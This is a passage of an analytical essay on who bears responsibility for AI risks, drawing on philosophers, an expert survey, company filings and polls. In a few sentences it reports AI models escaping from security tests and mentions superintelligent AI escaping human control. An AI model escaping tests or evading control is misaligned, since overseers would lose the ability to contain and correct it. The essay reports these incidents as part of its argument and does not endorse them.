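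Sinnott-Armstrong also puts politics first. If a government neglects an unsafe bridge, he says, a citizen has no duty to fill in a crack herself, even if the bridge would be safe if everyone filled one. Her duty is to press the government to repair it. He also thinks it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal than just to stay home. The course notes *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)* contrast the bridge with a government that stops teaching children to read, in which case parents plausibly would have to teach their own. Testing a frontier model is like repairing the bridge, but supervising a child's use of a chatbot is more like teaching her to read, so parents may have to do it themselves if the government doesn't.

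An obvious problem with Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is that it may also excuse political inaction. If one drive is too small to matter, one vote or letter seems too small as well. A defender can answer that a vote has a small chance of deciding an election, but this is Kagan's reply, and anyone who uses it for votes has to consider whether it also applies to drives and subscriptions.

The results can differ. Suppose a proposed law would halve the danger from ten releases like the one above, preventing 5,000 expected deaths. One candidate is 20 percentage points more likely than the other to get the law passed by Congress, and each vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election.

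| What she does | Calculation | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels her subscription | 1,000 × 1/100,000,000 | 0.00001 |
| Votes for the candidate | 5,000 × 0.2 × 1/10,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Persuades 1,000 subscribers to cancel | 0.00001 × 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Brings 1,000 extra supporters to the polls | 0.0001 × 1,000 | 0.1 |

All these figures are invented, and different ones could change the order. In a district where one party always wins, the vote is worth almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that she can tell whether the law would help, and someone who thinks it would mostly delay new medicines should vote the other way. But a law covers every developer in the country, whereas a customer who cancels affects only one and may take her money to a less careful rival. Organising others multiplies the effect of voting or cancelling, though it can take months, which most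 people with jobs and families would struggle to find.

Organisers can also press buyers much larger than any household. Young describes how activists pushed universities and city governments to take responsibility for the conditions in which their clothing was made. In April 2003, Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several labour conditions. Manufacturers that fell short could lose a whole city's orders, though the vote doesn't show that any factory improved. Residents could similarly ask their city to buy AI services only from developers that accept outside audits.

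Asking for a particular change also avoids a weakness of simple boycotts. According to Young, anti-sweatshop activists rarely asked for a factory to close, since two more were likely to open elsewhere. A developer that loses customers without knowing why may respond by cutting its prices or its safety budget. If the same customers say they will return when it publishes an audit, it has a reason to publish one.

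### Do companies push their responsibility onto users?

Steffen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *It's Not the AI*, think users deserve more attention. They worry that people let AI think for them because they love convenience and certainty, and so gradually lose the habit of judging for themselves. They propose ten commandments, including limiting dependence on AI, protecting private data, disclosing AI use, and checking AI's answers before acting on them. They say parents should guide their children's use, and employees who don't understand the tools at work should ask for training. They conclude that responsible use is "up to each of us".

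In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that a trend towards moralising individual use of AI deflects attention from companies and governments. Their first example is the backlash from fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. Another is the notice under ChatGPT's answers, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which leaves the checking to users although the system's confident tone invites trust. Companion apps such as Character.ai similarly remind users that they are not talking to a real person, while the companies keep the designs that make people forget it.

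Maitra and colleagues also argue that blaming users is counterproductive. They say that public attention is limited, and that research on climate debates suggests stories about personal virtue tend to crowd out stories about political change. The same could plausibly happen with AI, but their evidence comes from other subjects. The opposite could also happen, if people who start by worrying about their own use of AI go on to ask what the company is doing.

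The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Steffen and colleagues also want organisations to audit their AI systems and set up governance boards, and they support the EU AI Act. Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some responsibility, and they think courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI. The two sides still disagree about how far a company may rely on its users to be careful.

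A user's responsibility should depend on what the user can do. A lawyer has the training to look up a case before she cites it, and her client pays her to do so. A lonely fourteen-year-old can't redesign a companion app to be less addictive, and a reminder that the app isn't human may do little to help him stop using it. The company can change the design and find out how many users ignore the reminder. If it knows that most do, it can't treat the reminder as an adequate safeguard.

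Even the lawyer's duty doesn't reduce the developer's. If she fails to check a case the model invented, she has wronged her client, but the developer still has a reason to make its model invent fewer cases. One party can gain responsibility of this kind without another losing any.

The commandments also address some risks much better than others. Checking answers and limiting dependence can protect a user's work and judgement. Steffen and colleagues also mention superintelligent AI escaping human control and call for vigilance, but a user who follows all ten commandments has very little influence over that danger. Claude's subscribers, for example, could not have closed the internet connection in Anthropic's security tests, however careful they had been.

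## Does giving the powerful more responsibility give them more power?

Deciding who is responsible for AI risks can also affect who controls AI. Persson and Hedlund imagine an organisation whose annual meeting makes the board responsible for the finances but gives it no right to make decisions about them. They think this would be both immoral and irrational. In their view, anyone who assigns a duty must also grant the influence needed to fulfil it.

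That is fair to the board, but it leads to an objection to giving companies and governments the greater duty:

1. Anyone who has a duty should have the influence needed to fulfil it.
2. If companies and governments have a greater duty than private individuals to reduce AI risks, they should therefore have more influence over AI.
3. They already have far more influence than private individuals, and it would be bad to widen the gap.
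4. Giving them the greater duty therefore has a serious cost.

Persson and Hedlund also warn that assigning responsibility based on ability, or on who creates the risks, tends to strengthen people who are already influential.

Giving responsibility to those who already have influence does not necessarily give them more. A developer already controls its model, so a duty to test the model gives it no new power and takes away its freedom not to test. The danger is greater when a company uses its duty to justify keeping or extending its control, for example by refusing to let outsiders set safety standards on the grounds that it is responsible for safety.

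### Equality and need

Two of Persson and Hedlund's five principles, equality and need (meaning vulnerability to AI's effects), could spread responsibility more widely. Each principle can apply to how people divide the duty itself or to the results of dividing it.

| | As a rule for dividing the duty | As a goal for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal share | Choose the division that makes AI's risks and benefits more equal |
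| Need | Vulnerable people have a larger share, or a smaller one | Choose the division that makes AI safer for vulnerable people |

The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested, in discussing climate change, that people should start from equal shares and depart from them only for good reasons. With AI, such reasons are easy to find. If a safety test takes 200,000 hours of skilled work and a country's 100 million adults divide it equally, each owes about seven seconds of work that most of them lack the skills to do. Money is easier to divide, since each adult could pay 20 cents if the test costs $20 million.

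Persson and Hedlund agree that responsibility can't be divided completely equally while people differ so much in knowledge, power and money. But they argue that if morality requires a more equal division, it also requires people to reduce the inequalities that prevent it. A government might have to teach its citizens about AI before expecting them to help guide it.

Unequal duties may be the best way to reach equal results. For example, a company's engineers can remove a bias from a model more easily than the people it harms can. Persson and Hedlund still think involving more groups in decisions would probably spread the risks and benefits more evenly, because decision-makers would hear more perspectives. That is plausible but far from certain, since a majority can use its influence to push risks onto a minority. A city's voters might, for instance, choose to test error-prone police cameras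 only in its poorest district.

Some writers on climate change think the people most vulnerable to it should protect themselves, because they need protection most. More often, writers hold that people who are already poor should not have to pay as well. Persson and Hedlund adapt Karl Marx's slogan "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" to AI. If the goal is to make vulnerable people safer, they argue, AI should benefit those most vulnerable to it, and those most able to guide it in that direction should do so. That leaves much of the work to companies and governments.

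### Excusing people and excluding them

Suppose a city plans to use an AI model to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. Claimants are most vulnerable to its mistakes, but officials leave them off the committee that decides what the model should treat as suspicious, to spare them extra work. Nobody on the committee knows that employers often pay cleaners at irregular intervals, so the model flags hundreds of honest cleaners.

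Persson and Hedlund fear that if vulnerable people have less responsibility for guiding AI, others may conclude that they need less influence, or deliberately use this as an excuse to exclude them. They think it makes good sense to excuse poor countries from the cost of cutting emissions, because that is mainly a burden. Guiding AI also takes time and sometimes money, but it gives people a chance to shape a technology that affects them. Giving vulnerable people more responsibility would put pressure on everyone else to give them more influence. Persson and Hedlund therefore favour at least some responsibility for individuals, and more for those who are more vulnerable.

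Their warning is sound, but it doesn't follow from the principle that a duty requires influence, because that principle doesn't imply that people without a duty should have no influence. A patient has no duty to perform her own operation, yet the surgeon needs her consent because it is her body. Similarly, the claimants should have a say because the model could cost them their income, whether or not they have a duty to improve it.

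A right to take part would protect the claimants better than a duty. If taking part were a duty, officials could blame a single mother for missing the committee's meetings and tell her that she shared responsibility for the model's mistakes. A right would let her send someone else or stay at home. The city would still have to make the right usable by paying for her time and explaining how the model works.

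### Who chooses the values in "ethics by design"?

The EU's expert group on AI gave designers the kind of duty that, according to the objection, gives the powerful more power. Its "ethics by design" approach asked them to build values into AI systems before anyone had settled which values to include or how to choose them.

The choice matters because values can conflict. For example, Hedlund notes in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* that a larger dataset can help make a system less biased but may violate more people's privacy. An engineer can estimate how much bias would fall if she used a million more medical records, but she can't tell from her training whether this would justify using the records of patients who never agreed to it. If her job is to make the system ethical and nobody else has answered that question, she has to answer it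 herself.

Hedlund worries that giving designers more responsibility increases their influence at the expense of the public. Designers are also an unrepresentative group. About 92% of software developers in a 2021 global survey were men, and a few large companies dominate the industry. Hedlund fears that some perspectives will be lost, and calls for public discussion of the values that should guide design.

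A defender of ethics by design can reply that designers make such choices anyway. No technology is completely neutral, and a designer who never thinks about privacy still determines how much of it users will have. Giving designers an explicit duty might at least make these choices visible, but only if they have to publish what they chose and why. Even then, the public learns about the decisions without taking part in them.

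AI developers now make similar choices on a larger scale. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic's official decision-making gets "the final say" when those instructing Claude disagree about safety. They reason that people can't yet verify whether an AI model's values are good enough to trust, so someone must be able to correct it. They add that a company can't avoid shaping the character of a model it creates, because "even inaction is a kind of action".

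Commentators disagree about whether a company should have this role. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Frazier suggested that Anthropic had reconciled corporate AI development with the public interest. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* asks why a private company should make these decisions unilaterally. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about online content, published *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, which objects that Anthropic's document gives users no rights and no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. Askell and Carlsmith do rank those aims, with safety above helpfulness, but Anthropic chose the ranking.

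Anthropic's argument shows why a developer needs the power to correct its model, but not that the developer should have the final say on the model's values. If no public body has chosen those values, the company has to choose them, but it can treat its choice as provisional and accept a later decision by an elected legislature.

### Which duties need discretion?

Some obligations leave people far more choice than others about how to meet them. In *Responsibilities*, Goodin (1995) uses "duty" only for a requirement to perform a particular act, and calls a requirement to bring about a result a "responsibility". Someone responsible for seeing that a dog is fed may feed it herself or arrange for a neighbour to do it, but someone with a duty, in this narrow sense, to put food in its bowl at six o'clock has no such choice.

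AI developers can have requirements of both kinds.

| What the developer must do | What it must be free to decide |
|---|---|
| Prevent criminals from misusing its model | Which safeguards to use, whom to hire, how much to spend |
| Pay a safety fee | Almost nothing, if a public body sets the amount |
| Disclose serious accidents | Little, if the rule defines a serious accident |
| Submit to an audit | Almost nothing, if the auditor chooses what to inspect |
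| Stop using a model when a regulator orders it to | Almost nothing, except how to shut it down safely |

A developer needs some control to pay, disclose, submit to an audit or stop a model, such as access to its own money and the ability to switch the model off. But none of these duties requires a say over what AI is for or how much danger the public should accept. Audits and orders to stop reduce the developer's power. The objection that responsibility brings more power therefore holds only against duties that require discretion.

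Hedlund similarly concludes that general obligations could increase designers' influence, while more specific ones, such as keeping records that let others trace how they built a system, could constrain their work.

A company can still gain influence from a simple duty. If developers' fees supply 90% of a regulator's budget and each developer may withdraw its money at any time, the regulator's staff might hesitate to punish the largest payer. The same payment gives that developer much less influence if the legislature makes the fee compulsory and sets the regulator's budget. Similarly, if a developer must disclose serious accidents but decides for itself which ones are serious, it can keep embarrassing ones secret.

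A legislature cannot replace every broad duty with a list of acts, because a developer may discover a danger that no legislator thought of and must then be free to decide how to respond. Its discretion should extend only as far as the task requires. Goodin points out that if an act is required only because it is the one way to produce a result, the requirement lapses when another way appears. Powers should lapse in the same way. A developer might read customers' private conversations because it has no other way to detect attacks. If its engineers find a method that works without reading them, its duty to prevent attacks no longer justifies doing so.

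Broad duties also have no natural end when nobody can fully reach the goal. Goodin calls these "receding-target responsibilities". Perfect safety is such a goal, so a company with a duty to pursue it can always say that a little more control would make people a little safer. Someone else therefore has to decide when the extra safety is no longer worth the extra control.

### Giving the work to companies and the authority to the public

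The best reply to the objection is that companies can have the burdens of safety while the public keeps the authority to set its aims. Persson and Hedlund's example of the board allows for this, since the board needs power to spend but the annual meeting can still approve the budget, read the accounts and elect someone else. Medicine divides work and authority in a similar way. The blog post *Moral Responsibilities and Duties* gives the example of doctors' responsibility to keep patients' secrets and obtain their consent to treatment. A patient can release her doctor from his duty of secrecy.

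The division is harder to maintain when a technical choice also involves a political one. Suppose a developer can choose between two filters for an AI model that receives 1,000 dangerous requests and 10 million honest medical questions a day.

| | Dangerous requests that get through | Honest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter (blocks 99% of dangerous requests, refuses 5% of honest questions) | 10 | 500,000 |
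| Lenient filter (blocks 95% of dangerous requests, refuses 1% of honest questions) | 50 | 100,000 |

The strict filter stops 40 more dangerous requests a day but refuses 400,000 more honest questions, or 10,000 for each dangerous request. Engineers are best placed to measure these figures. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm the dangerous requests could do and how much the patients need answers. Patients have as good a claim as engineers to make that judgment. A public body could set limits on both kinds of error and let the developer choose any filter that meets them.

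For this to work, the public body needs its own experts and access to the developer's records. If it sees only the results for the strict filter, the developer has in effect made the decision. The body also needs the power to reject both filters and delay the release, or the developer can ignore its limits. And it has to hear from people like the benefit claimants, who may notice harms that the engineers and officials have not thought to measure.

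A few officials may in practice hold authority that formally belongs to the public. An official who can halt an AI model for safety reasons could threaten to halt one that criticises the president. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to apply three tests of legitimacy to anyone seeking power, including Anthropic: whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other checks can hold the powerful to account, and whether the powerful act openly. A regulator would come closer to passing if a statute limited its grounds for halting a model and it had to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

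Elections also leave out many of the people at risk. Hackers may use a developer's model to attack a hospital in a country with no AI industry, and the patients there can't vote in the developer's home country. That country's government could let foreign governments see its safety findings and object before a model is released. This would give the patients some influence, but less than the home country's own voters have.

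When a government hands safety work to companies, its citizens remain responsible too. In *Government house utilitarianism*, Goodin argues that utilitarians, who judge acts and institutions by the well-being they produce, would often give particular people special responsibility for a task because this does more good. But everyone remains responsible for the consequences of that division and shares the blame if it fails. If Goodin is right, the principle behind the objection also supports the public's authority, because citizens have a duty to correct a bad division of responsibility and so need enough influence to take a task away from a company that does it badly.

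## Do experts and companies accept this allocation?

If citizens have a duty to correct a bad division of responsibility, it matters what they think a good one would be. Pollsters have asked them. Researchers have asked AI experts similar questions and have searched companies' documents for signs that the companies recognise the risks.

### How 272 experts rated seven groups

The largest expert study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after seeing the spread of ratings and reading each other's reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.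 Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions.

The responsibility scale ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the researchers treated as one group, also had a median of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually had a median of 2 or 3.

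The experts also rated how vulnerable each group was, and the order was nearly the reverse of their ranking for responsibility. AI users and affected members of the public had a median vulnerability rating of 4 or 5 for almost every risk. Developers typically had a median of 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits or lose their reputation but would escape much of the direct harm.

The researchers point out that other dangerous industries divide responsibility the same way. Passengers are the most vulnerable to plane crashes, but engineers and regulators have to prevent them. Aviation law gives engineers strong reasons to protect other people. The researchers think comparable rules for AI are new or missing, so developers can take risks that mostly threaten others.

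Some experts disagreed with the majority. One, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife and said that if society blamed manufacturers more than attackers for stabbings, manufacturers would end up making blunt knives. Another said that most toxic content comes from users who provoke the model into producing it. A third, writing about privacy, gave the main responsibility to the company that builds AI into its own service, because that company decides which data to collect and how long to keep it.

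The privacy expert has a good point, since a hospital that stores patients' conversations with a chatbot can delete them, while the chatbot's developer may not be able to. The comparison with knives is weaker, because a knife maker can't control how a knife is used after selling it, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can still refuse a request, close an account or change the model.

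The researchers' definition of consensus also allowed some disagreement. They required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median, and most to fall exactly on it. With a median of 4, some experts could have rated developers moderately responsible and others primarily responsible.

### What a rating of 4 can mean

The survey's definition of responsibility combined obligation (a duty to lead) with capability and causal influence, so the ratings don't show which principle the experts held or, strictly speaking, who they thought had the greater duty. An expert who scored each part separately and averaged the scores could rate one actor above another that they thought had the greater duty.

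| | Obligation | Capability | Causal influence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Member of the public | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This expert gives the developer an overall rating twice as high as the one they give the public, but believes the public has the stronger obligation. Probably nobody in the survey thought this, but the final ratings would look the same if they had. The researchers list the combined question as one of the study's limitations.

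The experts' written comments are more informative. One appealed to ability, writing that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Another held developers responsible because "they decide the model design", which is closer to the risk-based principle. A third argued from effectiveness, comparing AI developers to social media platforms and calling the platforms "the best point of intervention". Experts who accept different principles evidently gave similar ratings. The researchers published only a selection of the comments, so readers can't tell from them how many experts held each view.

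Of the 227 experts whose type of employer the researchers list, nine worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government. Most of the others were assigning the hardest work to somebody else. They may still be right, but the survey is poor evidence of what developers themselves accept. About 79% of the experts whose region is known came from North America or Europe, so the ratings are also poor evidence of how people in countries with no AI industry would divide the work.

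### What large companies acknowledge

A company that accepts responsibility for a risk might be expected to mention it publicly. In *Unmitigated?*, the same team studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks. Human reviewers then checked each company's results.

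Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. The team estimates that 62% of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system might act against human goals or values. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems. Companies were generally no more likely to acknowledge the risks the experts thought them most responsible for than they were to acknowledge other risks.

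These figures may understate companies' concern. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described a measure without naming any of the 24 risks. The team also left out documents about individual models, where developers often report their safety tests. A developer that discusses misalignment only in those documents would be recorded as not mentioning it.

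The sample also excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because none was a listed company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their models escaping from tests. If both counted as acknowledging misalignment, the figure for general-purpose developers would rise from two out of 13 to four out of 15 (27%), which is still far below the figure for discrimination.

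However, acknowledging a risk is much easier than accepting a duty to reduce it. A bank that warns its shareholders about criminals using AI to defraud it is describing a danger to itself, and companies seem to write mostly about dangers of this kind. Among the largest 100 companies, each extra point on the experts' five-point scale of a sector's vulnerability to a risk was associated with a 7.4 percentage point higher chance that a company acknowledged that risk. This makes sense for annual reports, which companies write for investors, but it means a developer can publish a thorough report for its shareholders and leave out the main dangers it creates for everyone else.

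The team proposes that all large companies report on a few common risks, on others to which their sector is especially vulnerable, and on those they are responsible for addressing because of their role in AI. The last requirement would make developers discuss misalignment publicly. Some evidence from climate policy suggests that such rules change behaviour. *Unmitigated?* cites a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government made them publish the figures. But misalignment is harder to measure than emissions, so a developer could satisfy a similar rule with a vague paragraph.

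Companies' promises are more direct evidence of what they accept. The White House accord and the published safety frameworks show that the leading developers accept some duty to reduce the risks they create. These commitments don't show that the developers accept as large a duty as the experts would assign them, or that they would fulfill it if it became expensive.

### Influence as a reason for responsibility

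Hedlund and Persson (2025), in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, interviewed people with influence over AI about responsibility for making it safe and compatible with democracy. The interviewees came from research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and campaigning organisations. Their views differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for dividing responsibility.

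Influence is close to ability, but it also overlaps with creating risk. A research director who decides how her company trains its next model can make it safer or more dangerous. Someone who says the director is responsible because of her influence could have either ability in mind.

The interviewees were influential themselves, so the view that influence brings responsibility gives them more to do. This is slight evidence for the view, because people have less reason to fool themselves into believing something that burdens them. But responsibility can also bring status and a say in decisions, and an expert may enjoy being told that the future of AI depends on people like her. Interviews of this kind also show the range of people's reasons better than they show how common each one is.

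Hedlund and Persson also report that several interviewees thought about responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would require. This is useful because two people can agree that a company is "highly responsible" for preventing cyberattacks without realizing that one means publishing advice and the other means delaying a release by six months.

### What the public thinks

In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered American voters, chosen at random from a national voter file, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility and 51% thought the federal government should (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The margin of error is three percentage points, so the poll doesn't establish whether voters would put the industry or the government first.

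An earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, asked who should oversee AI, and the results look very different.

| | Should have a great deal of responsibility (May 2026) | Should oversee AI (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 54% | 28% |
| Federal government | 51% | 35% (Congress 24%, president 11%) |
| State governments | 39% | 26% |
| Nobody | – | About 10% |

Voters probably had not changed their minds much in five months. The May figures add up to well over 100%, so many people must have given a great deal of responsibility to more than one body. The December figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that each person chose one answer. The questions also differ in meaning, since someone can consistently think that companies have a great deal of responsibility for AI and that a government should oversee them. In December, 61% chose some part of government, more than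 twice as many as chose the industry. That fits the idea that companies should restrain themselves and governments should enforce the rules.

British opinion seems similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a late 2024 survey of 3,513 people from a randomly recruited panel. The researchers made a special effort to include people with low incomes or few digital skills, whom surveys often miss. 58% of respondents wanted AI companies to share responsibility for the safe use of AI with an independent regulator. People aged 18 to 44 leaned towards companies, and those over 55 towards regulators. More than 75% thought it very important that the government or regulators, rather than private companies alone, have a range of safety powers.

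None of these figures directly compares companies with private individuals. A voter who says the technology industry has a great deal of responsibility might think users do too. The polls are therefore better evidence that people want companies and governments to act than that they want users to do less.

People can also assign a duty to someone they don't expect to fulfil it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 American adults in early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In a poll reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities of every age group and education level doubted that the government would do so. People who think the government has this duty but expect it to fail have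 a reason to want a back-up, such as courts or outside auditors.

### What agreement can show

Agreement among many people can be strong evidence that they are right. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed why, using the example of a vote. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and each judges independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of them copy the first person, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. And if they judge independently but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

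The experts in the Delphi survey were not fully independent, since they saw each other's ratings before giving their final ones. Many may also have learned the same approach to safety, in which manufacturers and regulators protect the public. But they probably have a better than even chance of being right about factual matters, such as whether a developer can make its model harder to misuse. Their agreement is therefore good evidence for the factual premises of the moral arguments, that developers create much of the risk and can reduce it.

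Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make a person an authority on whether creating a risk, or being able to reduce it, gives someone a duty. The survey's researchers think better evidence could settle most disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. For example, experts disagreed about whether companies that rent out computing power are responsible when other companies' AI systems interact in harmful ways. More data wouldn't settle that, because the answer depends partly on how much an indirect contribution to a harm should count.

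Large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before. In 1959, two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a national referendum rejected giving women the vote. The men had an interest in the outcome, and women, who had the strongest complaint, could not take part. A poll of American voters has a milder form of the same problem, because it leaves out patients abroad whose hospitals American AI models might endanger.

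People can also easily assign a duty to someone else when the question doesn't mention the downsides. A voter who wants companies to do more might answer differently if the pollster added that her subscription would cost $5 more a month, or that a new medical model would arrive six months later. If most people still assigned the duty to companies after hearing this, their answers would be better evidence of a considered moral view.

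Public opinion matters even where it is poor evidence of what is fair. A division of responsibility that people find grossly unfair is unlikely to work, as Persson and Hedlund warn, and Häggström's demand for democratic consent can't be met without voters' support. A legislature that made developers pay for testing could cite these polls as a sign that voters would support the law, but it would still need a moral argument to answer developers who called it unfair.
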